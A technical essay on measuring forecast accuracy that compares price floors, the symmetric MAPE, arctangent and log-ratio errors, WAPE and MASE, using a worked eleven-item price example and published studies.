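Suppose a price will end at either 0.50 or 2, with equal chances, and the analyst drops every outcome below 1. A forecaster who always says 2 scores 0%, because the only outcomes left are those where the price was 2. A forecaster who always says 1 scores 50%. If the analyst counted every outcome, the expected APE would be 150% for the forecaster who says 2 and 75% for the one who says 1.

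Gneiting's reweighting rule, which explains why the MAPE rewards low forecasts, also explains this result. The weights here are 0 for outcomes below the floor and 1 for all others, so forecasters do best by assuming that the price will end above the floor.

Under the MAPE, this incentive counteracts the bias towards low forecasts. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the analyst drops those that end below L, the forecast with the lowest expected APE is the square root of 100 × L. A floor of 1 makes 10 the best forecast, far below the median of 50. A floor of 25 makes the best forecast equal the median, but only by coincidence, and it discards a quarter of the outcomes.

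Analysts who leave out zero actuals because their APE is undefined are also applying a realised-price floor. In the supply-chain data of Davydenko and Fildes, 271 cases, or 4%, had zero demand. If these cases are omitted, a forecast of 500 units for a month with no demand does not affect the percentage score.

### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in public debate. People tend to judge forecasters after a financial crisis or an earthquake, so anyone who always predicts disaster looks wise. A skilled forecaster must either forecast honestly and look bad when disaster strikes, or exaggerate the risk.

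They demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One-third of the variance is predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part of each outcome and reports it. The "unconditional" forecaster always forecasts 0. The "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of the perfect forecaster's forecasts. The table gives their mean absolute errors.

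| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.06, and they are so high partly because of unpredictable luck. The perfect forecaster's predictions for them average only 0.69, while the extremist's average 3.19, which is closer.

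A price floor usually has a much weaker effect, because it drops a few low outcomes instead of keeping only a few high ones. Dropping the lowest 5% of outcomes in this simulation would raise the average of the rest by only 0.11, so adding 2.5 to every forecast would still be a terrible strategy. The incentive to exaggerate is strongest for items that could end on either side of the floor. A floor of 1 hardly affects the forecast for an item last seen at 90, but it could greatly affect one for an item last seen at 1.20.

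When Lerch and colleagues made most of the variation predictable, the perfect forecaster also ranked first on the highest outcomes. A floor on realised prices therefore does little harm if forecasters can predict each price almost exactly.

Economic data are rarely that predictable. The same researchers compared four models' forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Two models used only past inflation, and two also used economic growth, unemployment and interest rates. One model of each type had fixed parameters, and the other had parameters that could change over time. The models gave probability forecasts, so the table uses a score that extends the absolute error to such forecasts. Lower scores are better.

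| Model, forecasting the current quarter | All quarters | Quarters with inflation above 0.98% |
|---|---|---|
| Past inflation, fixed parameters | 0.167 | 0.214 |
| Past inflation, changing parameters | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Four variables, fixed parameters | 0.170 | 0.203 |
| Four variables, changing parameters | 0.162 | 0.302 |

The four-variable model with fixed parameters ranks last over all quarters but first in the high-inflation ones. Only about 10% of the quarters, roughly eleven, had such high inflation, so chance may explain some of the change in rank. In those quarters, all four models also appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is stranger and harder to dismiss. Over all quarters, each did worse at the longer range, as one would expect.

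### Dropping items by their forecast price

A forecast-price floor lets forecasters avoid difficult items. P's largest percentage errors on the eight ordinary items were on items 4, 5 and 11. If P had predicted 0.99 for those three, a floor of 1 would have removed them from its score. Its MdAPE on the remaining five would have been 6% instead of 9%, and its MAPE 6.6% instead of 17.3%, even though 0.99 is an absurd forecast for item 11, whose last observed price was 90. Forecasters cannot know beforehand which errors will be largest, but they often know which items are hardest to predict.

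The floor can be unfair even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose an item's final price is 3. A forecast of 1.10 has an APE of 63%, while a forecast of 0.90 is further off but receives no penalty because it falls below the floor.

One possible fix is to drop an item for everyone if any forecast for it is below the floor. All forecasters are then scored on the same items, but any one of them can still remove an item by forecasting below the floor. P's three forecasts of 0.99 would remove items 4, 5 and 11 from everyone's scores, leaving MdAPEs of 6% for P, 12.5% for the naive forecast and 18% for Q.

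*Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes similar tactics for rainfall. A weather agency compares how well two systems, A and B, predict heavy rain, and B's developers see A's forecast before issuing their own. If the agency scores only the hours for which at least one system predicted 20 mm or more, B's developers can add an hour to the comparison by predicting exactly 20 mm, and they gain by doing so whenever they expect 20 mm to score better than A's forecast. If the agency selects hours by A's forecast alone, B's developers can no longer influence the selection, but A's developers can keep every forecast below 20 mm, which leaves no hours to score.

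Grouping cases by forecast is still useful for checking a single forecaster. An analyst might take all the items for which P predicted about 50 and see whether their prices were typically about 50. Lerch and colleagues consider this check sound but warn against grouping by outcome. Grouping by forecast becomes risky when the analyst uses the groups to rank competitors who know the rule.

### Using a price known in advance

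A prior-price floor avoids both problems. Competitors cannot change a price that the market has already set, so everyone is scored on the same items. The floor also gives them no reason to change their forecasts. Let z be the prior price, and let w(z) be 1 if the analyst keeps the item and 0 if not. If S(F, A) is the error score for a forecast F and an actual A, the forecast's expected contribution to the total is

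w(z) × E[S(F, A) | z].

The forecaster already knows z, so w(z) multiplies the expected score of every possible forecast by the same number. The floor therefore doesn't change the best forecast for an included item. With a realised-price floor, the weight depends on A, so it stays inside the expectation and changes which outcomes count.

This works only if the price is older than every forecast. If one forecaster submits on Monday and another on Friday, a floor based on Thursday's price selects items partly by what happened after the first forecast. The analyst should use a price from Monday or earlier for both.

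In the example, a floor of 1 on the last observed price changes the ranking under both percentage scores.

| Score | P | Naive forecast | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| MdAPE, all eleven items | 30% | 12.5% | 20% |
| MdAPE, floor of 1 | 9% | 11.25% | 17% |
| MAPE, all eleven items | 348.9% | 382.3% | 349.3% |
| MAPE, floor of 1 | 17.3% | 13.1% | 17.8% |

By MdAPE, P moves from last to first, because the near-zero items no longer shift the median.

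Leaving out the cheap items moves the naive forecast from last to first by MAPE. Its forecast for item 1 was 0.60, only 0.10 higher than P's and Q's, but that difference added 500 percentage points to its total. On the remaining items, it beats P because it has no error above 20%, while P has three of at least 30%. The two scores still rank different forecasts first, but now because of how P and the naive forecast performed on ordinary items.

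A floor on the prior price does not correct the score's biases. If a price last seen at 1.20 is equally likely to end at 0.50 or 2, a floor of 1 keeps the observation in either case. Of the forecasts 0.50, 1 and 2, 0.50 then has the lowest expected APE, at 37.5%.

### How high should the floor be?

The analyst should be able to justify the floor without looking at the scores. One possible basis is the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change. If prices are rounded to the nearest penny, the rounding error can be as large as half a penny, which is 25% of a price of 0.02 but only 1% of a price of 0.50. An analyst who wants to keep rounding errors to at most 1% would set the floor at 0.50.

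The floor can also be based on cost. If a buyer pays 1 to handle each order, it makes little difference whether the item costs 0.02 or 0.50, so a floor of 1 is reasonable. A third basis, and the one most directly related to the problem, is the usual size of the forecast error. In the example, the naive forecast has a median absolute error of 5, which suggests a floor of about 5.

Floors of 1 and 5 remove the same three items. A floor of 0.50 removes only item 3 and produces a different ranking, because rounding accounts for very little of the error on the cheap items. The tick size is therefore better treated as a minimum.

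The table shows how the MdAPEs change with the floor on the last observed price.

| Floor | Items left | P | Naive forecast | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 30% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 20% | 12.5% | 19% |
| 0.55 | 9 | 10% | 12.5% | 18% |
| 1 | 8 | 9% | 11.25% | 17% |
| 15 | 7 | 8% | 10% | 16% |
| 20 | 6 | 7% | 11.25% | 17% |
| 40 | 4 | 9% | 10% | 17% |
| 50 | 3 | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 60 | 2 | 20% | 11.25% | 20.5% |

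P ranks first at every floor from just above 0.50 up to 45, so its lead does not depend on setting the floor at exactly 1. The naive forecast leads at lower floors because of the near-zero items. It leads again at 60, where only two items remain, including item 11, P's largest miss.

With more forecasters, a plot is easier to read than a table. The horizontal axis shows the floor, preferably on a logarithmic scale, and each forecaster has a line showing its rank. The number of items left at each floor should appear underneath, because ranks based on a handful of items are unreliable. The ranking is stable if the lines stay level over a wide range around the chosen floor. If they cross close to it, the analyst should report both rankings. An analyst who chose the floor after seeing the plot could pick the winner, since either P or the naive forecast can come first here.

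### Floors in published comparisons

Published floors differ in their level and in the price they apply to. The table includes one from *Metrics*, a documentation page for the electricity-price forecasting service EPF.

| Source | Floor | What it applies to | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davydenko and Fildes | 10 units | Actual monthly demand | Realised-value floor |
| *Metrics* | €1 per megawatt hour | Size of the actual price | Realised-price floor |
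| Buczyński and colleagues | 300 złoty | Listings that make up the actual price | Realised-price floor |
| Trirat and colleagues | $0.50 | Share price before an event | Prior-price floor |

Davydenko and Fildes used the 10-unit floor from an earlier study and found that many of the remaining cases still had an APE above 100%, meaning that the error was larger than the actual demand. A single floor cannot suit products with very different sales. Demand of 200 units is normal for a product that sells about 200 a month but low for one that usually sells 2,000. Before relying on a floor, an analyst should therefore count how many APEs above 100% remain, which in the example is none with a floor of 1.

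EPF's floor has the same weakness. It keeps a price of €2, and a miss of €3.50, the average in its documentation's example of mean absolute error, is 175% of that price. A prior-price floor might not do much better, because electricity prices can fall from ordinary levels to almost nothing within hours. EPF sensibly uses the mean absolute error as its main score and trains its models to minimise it, so the MAPE's floor should do little to inflate their forecasts.

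The 300-złoty floor in the second-hand electronics benchmark changes the actuals themselves, because Buczyński and colleagues removed cheaper listings before averaging the rest into a daily price. They chose the floor, along with a ceiling of 30,000 złoty, to match the price range of a business that rents out electronics by subscription. If half of a phone's listings are at 250 złoty and half at 350, the recorded price is 350 instead of 300. The recorded price can never fall below 300 as the phone loses value, which may make cheap phones look easier to forecast than they are.

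The researchers' check of their recorded prices is weak evidence for this. They compared the recorded prices of five items with what the business sold them for. Four were within 10%, but the cheapest, a Samsung Galaxy A13, was recorded at 730 złoty and sold for 400. Listings matched to the wrong phone could also explain the gap. The effect on the overall results is probably small, since 90% of the recorded prices were above 1,115 złoty. The researchers caution that the models might rank differently on cheaper goods.

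The floor in *MacroLens* is the best designed of the four. One of the benchmark's tasks is to predict a share's return over the 63 days after an economic event. The return is the change in price divided by the price before the event, so a share that rises from $0.01 to $0.03 has a return of 200%. Trirat and colleagues drop shares that cost less than $0.50 before the event, so the floor applies to the denominator, which forecasters know in advance.

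The low floor is meant to remove rounding noise while keeping most low-priced shares. For comparison, the US Securities and Exchange Commission uses $5 in its definition of a penny stock. A sensitivity plot would be especially useful for this task because the best eight methods finished within half a percentage point of one another.

A prior-price floor does not exclude items whose prices collapse later. If an item last seen at 12 falls to 0.05, a forecast of 12 has an APE of 23,900%. Dropping the item afterwards would turn the rule into a realised-price floor and hide a failure that mattered to anyone who bought at 12. The median limits the effect of a few such collapses, but if they are common, a percentage score is the wrong choice.

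### Scoring the cheap items separately

The main drawback of any floor is that the score no longer covers the cheap items. P's MdAPE of 9% applies only to items whose last observed price was 1 or more, so it is no use to a shop that sells mostly items costing a few pennies. The analyst should state the floor, which price it applies to and how many items it removed, and give a separate score for those items in money. In the example, P, Q and the naive forecast all have a mean absolute error of 0.44 on the three cheap items. The percentage errors made the naive forecast look worse, with a MAPE of 1,367% against 1,233% for P and Q.

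An analyst may instead want to know how well forecasters predict high and low outcomes, whatever the items cost beforehand. Taggart shows how to do this without dropping any cases or rewarding exaggeration. For the absolute error and a threshold a, the method splits each error into two parts:

|F − A| = |max(F, a) − max(A, a)| + |min(F, a) − min(A, a)|.

The first part measures the error above the threshold, and the second measures the error below it. The true median is a best forecast for each part as well as for the total. In the example where the price ends at 0.50 or 2, with a threshold of 1, forecasts of 1 and 2 both have an expected error of 0.50 on the upper part, so a forecaster who always says 2 no longer has an advantage.

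Taggart applied the same idea to squared errors in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes and a threshold of 10. System A was more accurate for low outcomes and system B for high ones.

| Mean squared error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Part below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Part above 10 | 3.53 | 1.36 |
| Total | 4.14 | 4.02 |

The two systems' totals do not differ significantly, but the difference in each part is far larger than chance would explain. Taggart suggests using A when both systems forecast less than 10 and B when both forecast more. If the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of 10, one option is to average them.

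## Alternatives that change the formula for each observation

A price floor keeps near-zero items from distorting a percentage score by excluding them. To keep every item, an analyst can instead change the formula so that the error grows more slowly as the actual approaches zero. The main options are the symmetric MAPE, the arctangent error and the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual. All three limit how much a few cheap items can add to a mean, but they don't stop those items from shifting a median.

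### The symmetric MAPE

The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) is the mean of

2|F − A| / (|F| + |A|), expressed as a percentage.

The sMAPE divides each absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the actual, so no error can exceed 200%. Q's error for item 1 is 2 × 0.48 / 0.52, or 185%, compared with an APE of 2,400%. The sMAPE is 54.8% for P and 55.6% for Q. The three cheapest items still supply about four-fifths of each score, but P's lead is harder to reverse than it was under the MAPE. Q would have had to predict 0.30 instead of 0.50 for item 1, whereas lowering that forecast by one penny was enough under the MAPE.

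Hyndman's Hyndsight post on percentage errors describes several incompatible versions of the formula. J. Scott Armstrong proposed an "adjusted MAPE" in 1985 that divided by F + A, without absolute values. Benito Flores halved it in 1986. Makridakis introduced the name "symmetric MAPE" in 1993 and divided by |F + A|, but the 2000 report on the M3 competition returned to Armstrong's denominator. The version above comes from a 2004 working paper by Chen and Yang.

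Apart from Flores's halving, the versions agree when all forecasts and actuals are positive, but they can differ widely when signs are mixed. For the German electricity price of −€0.92, a forecast of €0.80 has an error of −2,867% by Armstrong's formula, 2,867% by Makridakis's and 200% by Chen and Yang's. Chen and Yang's is the most sensible, but it gives 200% whenever the forecast and the actual have opposite signs, so a forecast of €500 would score the same. In M3, all the actuals were positive but some forecasts were negative. Hyndman could not reproduce the published scores with any of the definitions.

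The sMAPE is still used despite its problems. The M4 competition ranked point forecasts by a weighted average of the sMAPE and the MASE, and displayed both separately, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. Demand-planning software also offers the sMAPE as a standard score, as Infor's *Error Analysis* documentation shows. Hyndman sees little point in using it except to compare new methods with the published M3 results.

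The name is also misleading, because the score treats equal misses above and below the actual differently, as Goodwin and Lawton (1999) showed in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*. If the actual is 100, a forecast of 110 has an error of 9.5% and a forecast of 90 has one of 10.5%. The gap widens with the size of the miss, to 67% for a forecast of 200 and 200% for a forecast of 0. The score does treat misses by the same factor equally, so forecasts of 50 and 200 both score 67%. Hewamalage and colleagues note that the sMAPE may therefore favour models that forecast slightly too high, which could suit a business that loses more from underestimates.

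When the actual is exactly zero, any nonzero forecast gets an error of 200%, so forecasts of 0.01 and 1,000 score the same for an item that turns out to be free. A forecast of 0 gives 0/0, which is undefined. If the software counts that as a perfect forecast, changing the forecast from 0 to 0.01 raises the error on that item from 0% to 200%.

The sMAPE can still be much better than the MAPE when exact zeros are rare. In the German electricity results of Lago and colleagues, the sMAPE ranking matched the mean absolute error ranking, except that it placed network 3 behind networks 1 and 2.

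### The arctangent error

Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, treat the APE as a slope and score its angle. The mean arctangent absolute percentage error is the mean of

arctan(|F − A| / |A|),

measured in radians. It runs from 0 to π/2, or about 1.571. Small errors hardly change, since an APE of 10% becomes 0.0997, but the 2,400% on item 1 becomes only 1.529. The mean is 0.514 for P and 0.520 for Q, with about three-quarters of each coming from the three cheapest items.

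As with the sMAPE, when the actual is zero, every nonzero forecast gets the maximum score and the score for a forecast of zero is undefined. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that correct predictions of zero can therefore make the metric undefined.

The arctangent error also retains much of the MAPE's bias towards low forecasts. A positive forecast below the actual has an APE below 100%, so its arctangent error is below π/4, half the maximum. In the earlier example of an item that will cost 10, 20 or 40 with equal probability, a forecast of 10 still has the lowest expected arctangent error, 0.369, against 0.416 for the median of 20. Under the sMAPE, a forecast of 20 has the lowest expected error.

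### The log accuracy ratio

Chris Tofallis argued in 2015 for measuring errors by ln(F/A), the natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual. It is zero for a perfect forecast, positive for one that is too high and negative for one that is too low. Forecasts of twice the actual and half the actual give 0.693 and −0.693, so they count equally once the sign is removed.

The absolute log ratio has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. If the price of item 1 were a thousand times smaller, its APE would rise from 2,400% to about 2.5 million per cent, while its log error would rise from 3.2 to 10.1. This growth is slow enough to avoid the infinite expected error that affects the MAPE. When prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and every forecast is 50, the expected log error is ln 2, equivalent to missing by a factor of two.

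The mean absolute log ratio is 0.759 for P and 0.767 for Q. On geometric average, P's forecasts were therefore off by a factor of e^0.759 = 2.14 and Q's by a factor of e^0.767 = 2.15.

In 2018, Morley, Brito and Welling, in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, turned the log ratio into a percentage. Their "median symmetric accuracy" is

100 × (exp(median of |ln(F/A)|) − 1).

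Despite the name, lower values are better. For an odd number of forecasts, the result equals the median error when each error is the absolute difference between the forecast and the actual, divided by the smaller of the two. A forecast of 50 for an actual of 100 therefore has an error of 100%, as does a forecast of 200.

Morley and colleagues tested this on a simulated series that varied over about five orders of magnitude. They made three sets of predictions by doubling every value, halving every value, and doubling or halving each value at random. The median symmetric accuracy was 100% for all three sets, and the sMAPE was 66.7% for all three. The MAPE was 100% for doubling, 50% for halving and 74.3% for the random mixture.

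Morley and colleagues also scored daily forecasts of the number of high-energy electrons reaching a satellite's orbit. One extreme overestimate raised the MAPE from 276% to about 263,000%, but the median symmetric accuracy only from 177.7% to 180.4%. Without that forecast, the sMAPE was 94.9%. They criticise this figure for suggesting a typical error below a factor of two, but a single symmetric error of 94.9% corresponds to a factor of 2.8, the same as a median symmetric accuracy of 177.7%. The two scores are therefore consistent, although the sMAPE is much harder to interpret.

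The log ratio requires positive forecasts and actuals. A zero in either makes it infinite, and a zero in both makes it undefined.

### The median still shifts

P and Q have median symmetric accuracies of 30% and 20%, the same as their MdAPEs. Without the three cheapest items, the scores are 9% and 17%. Replacing the APE with the log ratio removes the asymmetry between high and low forecasts, but the three cheapest items still shift the medians enough to put Q first.

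The forecasts for the three cheapest items are 25, 10 and 5 times the actual values, while no ordinary item's forecast is more than 1.4 times its actual value. Taking logarithms brings the large ratios closer to the others, but they remain the largest, so the median moves just as before.

The same applies to the arctangent, which increases whenever the APE does. The median arctangent error is therefore the arctangent of the MdAPE, 0.291 for P and 0.197 for Q. With an even number of forecasts, averaging the two middle arctangents can give a slightly different result and reverse the order of two nearly equal medians, but the shift remains.

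| Score | Error when only the actual is zero | P | Naive forecast | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sMAPE | 200% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 55.6% |
| Mean arctangent error | π/2 | 0.514 | 0.481 | 0.520 |
| Mean absolute log ratio | Infinite | 0.759 | 0.739 | 0.767 |
| Median symmetric accuracy | Infinite | 30% | 14.3% | 20% |

The naive forecast had the worst MAPE of the three but has the best score on every row. P is ahead of Q on all three means but behind on the median.

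Near-zero items can also distort measures of bias, such as the one Morley and colleagues propose, which converts the median of the signed log ratios to a percentage. For the naive forecast on the eight ordinary items, this measure is −11%, meaning that the forecast typically underestimates. Adding the three cheapest items, all of which the forecast overestimated, changes the result to +10%.

### What these scores reward

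The best forecast also differs between these formulas. The table gives the best single forecast under each one when prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100, with a median of 50.

| Score | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| MAPE | 0 |
| Mean squared log ratio | 37 |
| Mean arctangent error | 41 |
| Mean absolute log ratio | 50 |
| sMAPE | 56 |
| MdAPE or median arctangent error | 67 |
| Median symmetric accuracy | 71 |

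Forecasting the true median minimises the expected mean absolute log ratio for any distribution of positive prices, because taking logarithms does not change which value is in the middle. If the log ratios are squared, the best forecast is the geometric mean instead. An organiser who wants medians and needs errors measured as ratios should therefore average the absolute log ratios.

The best forecast under the median symmetric accuracy is the geometric mean of the two ends of the same half-probability interval that determines the MdAPE's best forecast. It does not generally equal the median. For prices spread evenly from 0 to 100, the interval runs from 50 to 100, so the best forecast is about 71, while the median is 50. For a lognormal distribution, the best forecast equals the median.

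None of these scores gives more weight to expensive items. Coleman gives larger actuals more weight by dividing the squared error by the actual, which he calls the Webster–Sainte-Laguë rule. A 2% miss then counts a thousand times as much for an area of 100,000 people as for one of 100. The rule reverses the MAPE's ranking of the two sets of population estimates described earlier, with an average loss of 11.08 for the first and 18.19 for the second. A third set has the highest MAPE, 2.5%, but the lowest average loss, 2.9.

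Coleman acknowledges that these losses have no intuitive interpretation. Near-zero actuals can still distort them, because the actual is in the denominator. For the eleven prices, the average loss is 2.88 for P and 2.78 for Q, and the three cheapest items account for more than half of each average.

### Adding a constant

A simple way to avoid dividing by zero is to add a constant c to the denominator, so that the error becomes |F − A| / (|A| + c). If c is tiny, errors can still be very large when the actual is at or near zero. With c = 0.01, a forecast of 0.50 for a free item has an error of 5,000%, and P's MAPE on the eleven prices is still 259%. Larger constants reduce these errors more.

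| Constant | MAPE of P | MAPE of Q | MdAPE of P | MdAPE of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 348.9% | 349.3% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 23.5% | 24.0% | 29.7% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 12.7% | 13.6% | 8.9% | 12.7% |

Q has the lower MdAPE when the constant is 1, and P does when it is 5. The ranking reverses at about 2.3, so an analyst who can choose the constant freely can also choose whether P or Q ranks first.

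The constant is defensible when it measures something in the same units as the data. If a buyer pays 1 to handle each order, the total cost of an item is A + 1 and the predicted total is F + 1, so dividing the forecast error by A + 1 gives an ordinary percentage error for the total cost. A constant of 5 would be equally reasonable if handling cost 5. In this example, though, 5 is only the naive forecast's median absolute error, so dividing by A + 5 does not give a percentage of anything the buyer pays.

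Researchers often add 1 to both the forecast and the actual value before taking a log ratio. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does this when comparing language models' predictions of how many people completed academic programmes with the true numbers. The actual count was zero in 209 of 608 cases, for which neither a percentage error nor a plain log ratio could be computed. With 1 added, predictions of 1 and 9 for a programme that nobody completed count as misses by factors of 2 and 10, whereas the sMAPE gives both the same error.

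One person is a natural unit for a count, but adding 0.5 instead would change those factors to 3 and 19. Because a third of the actuals are zero, it would be worth repeating such an analysis with another constant.

Prices have no such natural unit. With 1 added to both numbers, the miss on item 1 is 47% if the analyst records prices in whole currency units and 1,600% if in pennies. A modified sMAPE that Hewamalage and colleagues attribute to Suilin (2017) has the same weakness. By default, it adds 0.1 to the sum of the forecast and the actual and sets a minimum denominator of 0.6. P and Q score 48.0% and 48.9% in currency units but 54.7% and 55.5% in pennies. Hewamalage and colleagues call the modified sMAPE "rather ad-hoc" and object that one threshold cannot suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1.

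Morley and colleagues prefer a constant with a physical meaning, the instrument's detection threshold. They raise every forecast and actual below the threshold to that value before taking the ratio, because a particle detector can record zero when particles are present but too few to detect. A forecast below the threshold then receives no penalty when the detector records zero.

For prices, the equivalent is the level below which differences do not matter to the buyer. If that level is 1, all forecasts and actuals for the three cheapest items become 1, and their errors become zero. P's median symmetric accuracy falls to 6% and Q's to 15%, which puts P first. But these scores are lower than the 9% and 17% on the ordinary items alone, because the three zero errors pull the median down, just as three huge errors had pushed it up. Morley and colleagues warn that the method can overstate the quality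 of forecasts when values are often zero. For rare events, they suggest scoring whether the forecast and the actual fall on the same side of a threshold.

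## Alternatives that share one denominator

An analyst can add up the errors and divide the total once, instead of dividing each error by its own actual. A single near-zero price then cannot inflate the result. The denominator can be the sum of the actuals, the error of a benchmark forecast, or the usual size of past price changes.

### Dividing by the total of the actuals

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) is

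Σ|F − A| / Σ|A|, expressed as a percentage.

The eleven prices add up to 375.17. The absolute errors add up to 60.33 for P, 70.33 for Q and 45.33 for the naive forecast, which gives WAPEs of 16.1%, 18.7% and 12.1%. Leaving out the three cheapest items would change these only to 15.7%, 18.4% and 11.7%.

The WAPE is also the average of the APEs weighted by the actuals. The weight cancels the division by the actual, so item 1's APE of 2,400% adds only 0.13 percentage points to P's score. Some researchers call the WAPE the WMAPE, the normalised mean absolute error or the MAD/mean ratio.

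Expensive items dominate the WAPE instead. P's miss of 30 on item 11, which cost 100, is half of its total error. Without that item, P's WAPE would be 11.0%, the naive forecast's 12.8% and Q's 19.7%, so P would move from second place to first.

This weighting suits a buyer who buys one of each item and loses money in proportion to the error. A buyer who needs different quantities should multiply each error and price by the quantity. With 1,000 units of each of the three cheapest items and one of each of the others, P's WAPE rises to 255%. This reflects a real error in the total bill, which P's forecasts put at 1,934 when it is actually 545. WAPE is a poor choice for someone who needs a good forecast for every item, because even a terrible forecast for a cheap item hardly affects it.

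The denominator can still be close to zero if prices have mixed signs and the analyst adds them without taking absolute values. Electricity prices of −40, 10 and 31 add up to 1, so a miss of 5 on each gives a WAPE of 1,500%. With absolute values, the sum is 81 and the WAPE is 18.5%. Calculating a separate WAPE for each product can also produce a zero denominator if a product sold nothing.

Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, repeat Hyndman's warning that dividing errors by a series' mean assumes the mean is stable. If a price rises from 10 to 100 over the scored period, its mean represents neither the early prices nor the late ones.

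### Dividing by the error of a benchmark

The relative MAE is a forecaster's mean absolute error divided by a benchmark's on the same observations. With the naive forecast as the benchmark, P scores 60.33 / 45.33 = 1.33 and Q scores 1.55. Both did worse than the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed prices. A percentage score shows this only if the analyst also computes it for the naive forecast.

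For a fixed set of items, the WAPE and the relative MAE rank forecasters in the same order, because each divides the mean absolute error by a number that is the same for every forecaster. For the relative MAE, that number is the benchmark's MAE, which is near zero only if the benchmark was almost perfect on the whole set. The two scores can rank forecasters differently when an analyst calculates them separately for many series and then averages the results.

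### Dividing by past changes

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the replacement for the MAPE proposed in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, takes its denominator from the past. For one series it is

mean of |F − A| over the scored period / mean of |Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁| over past data.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the mean absolute error of the forecasts by that of a naive forecast on the past data. For seasonal data, the naive forecast is usually the value from one full cycle earlier, such as the same month of the previous year. The denominator is known before the forecasts are made, so scaling doesn't change which forecast has the lowest expected absolute error. For each observation, that forecast is still the median of the predictive distribution.

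A MASE of 1 means that the average miss was as large as the average past change, not that the forecaster tied with the naive forecast over the scored period. The naive forecast itself will score above 1 if prices become more volatile or if forecasts reach further ahead than the changes in the denominator. For a price that follows a random walk with normally distributed steps, the naive forecast's error grows with the square root of the horizon, so its MASE over the next twelve periods averages about 2.4.

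The eleven items have only one past price each, so to calculate a MASE we assume that each price had moved in the past, on average, by as much as it did this time. P's scaled error is then 4 / 2 = 2 on item 4 and 0.48 / 0.58 = 0.83 on item 1. Averaging the scaled errors over all eleven items gives a MASE of 1.31 for P and 1.35 for Q.

The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) replaces absolute values with squares and takes the square root of the ratio:

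√(mean of (F − A)² / mean of past (Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁)²).

The M5 competition, held in 2020 with sales data from Walmart, ranked point forecasts by a weighted average of RMSSEs, with weights based on the value of recent sales. Many products sold nothing on most days. If daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with an average below about 0.69, their median is zero, so forecasting zero sales minimizes the expected absolute error. RMSSE squares the errors, so the best forecast is the mean, which a shop can use to plan its stock.

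If an item has one forecast and its past changes are all the same size, its RMSSE equals its MASE. Squaring makes a difference when several squared errors are averaged before taking the root. If the analyst pools all eleven items, P's root mean squared error divided by the naive forecast's is 1.85, compared with 1.70 for Q. P scores worse because its error on item 11 accounts for 85% of its total squared error.

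| Score | P | Naive forecast | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAPE | 16.1% | 12.1% | 18.7% |
| Relative MAE | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| Relative root mean squared error | 1.85 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| MASE, with the assumed history | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Geometric mean of the item ratios | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.27 |

### Which average to use across series

The last two rows of the table average the same eleven ratios, but P is well behind the naive forecast by the arithmetic mean and slightly ahead by the geometric mean. Davydenko and Fildes raise this problem in the first of their two objections to the MASE. They show that the MASE is an arithmetic mean of the ratios of the forecaster's mean absolute error to the benchmark's, with each series weighted by its number of forecasts. If a forecaster halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean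 is 1.25, which suggests that the benchmark is better.

They call this a bias in favour of the benchmark. Their 2016 chapter adds that exchanging the two methods can reverse the verdict. In the two-series example, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, the mean is again 1.25, and each method appears to lose to the other. Their remedy is the average relative MAE,

exp(Σ nᵢ ln rᵢ / Σ nᵢ),

where rᵢ is the ratio for series i and nᵢ is the number of forecasts. This weighted geometric mean is 1 in the example, whichever method is the benchmark.

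The arithmetic mean is sometimes appropriate, however. If the benchmark's mean absolute error is 10 on both series, the forecaster's errors are 5 and 20, which total 25 against the benchmark's 20. A company that loses the same amount per unit of error on both series would be better off with the benchmark. The geometric mean measures the factor by which a method typically changes the error, which is more useful when the series measure unrelated things and their errors have no common cost.

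The geometric mean also needs several forecasts per series. With only one, it becomes a geometric mean of individual relative errors, which favours forecasters who are usually close and occasionally far off. Davydenko and Fildes illustrate this with two sets of simulated errors with the same variance, one from a bell curve and the other from a distribution with heavier tails. The heavy-tailed errors have 0.69 times the geometric mean of the others, about 0.80 times the mean absolute error, and the same root mean squared error.

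P's score of 0.97 has the same cause, so it is weak evidence that P beat the naive forecast. In Davydenko and Fildes's experiments, the distortion became negligible with more than four forecasts per series.

### Series that barely moved

Their other objection is that the benchmark's error can itself be close to zero, even when prices are high. Suppose an item costs 50 and its price changed only once in the last 100 days, by 0.10. The average daily change is 0.001. If the price stays at 50, a forecast of 51 has an APE of 2% but a scaled error of 1,000. Averaging that error with those of 99 series whose scaled errors are 1 raises the MASE from 1 to about 11.

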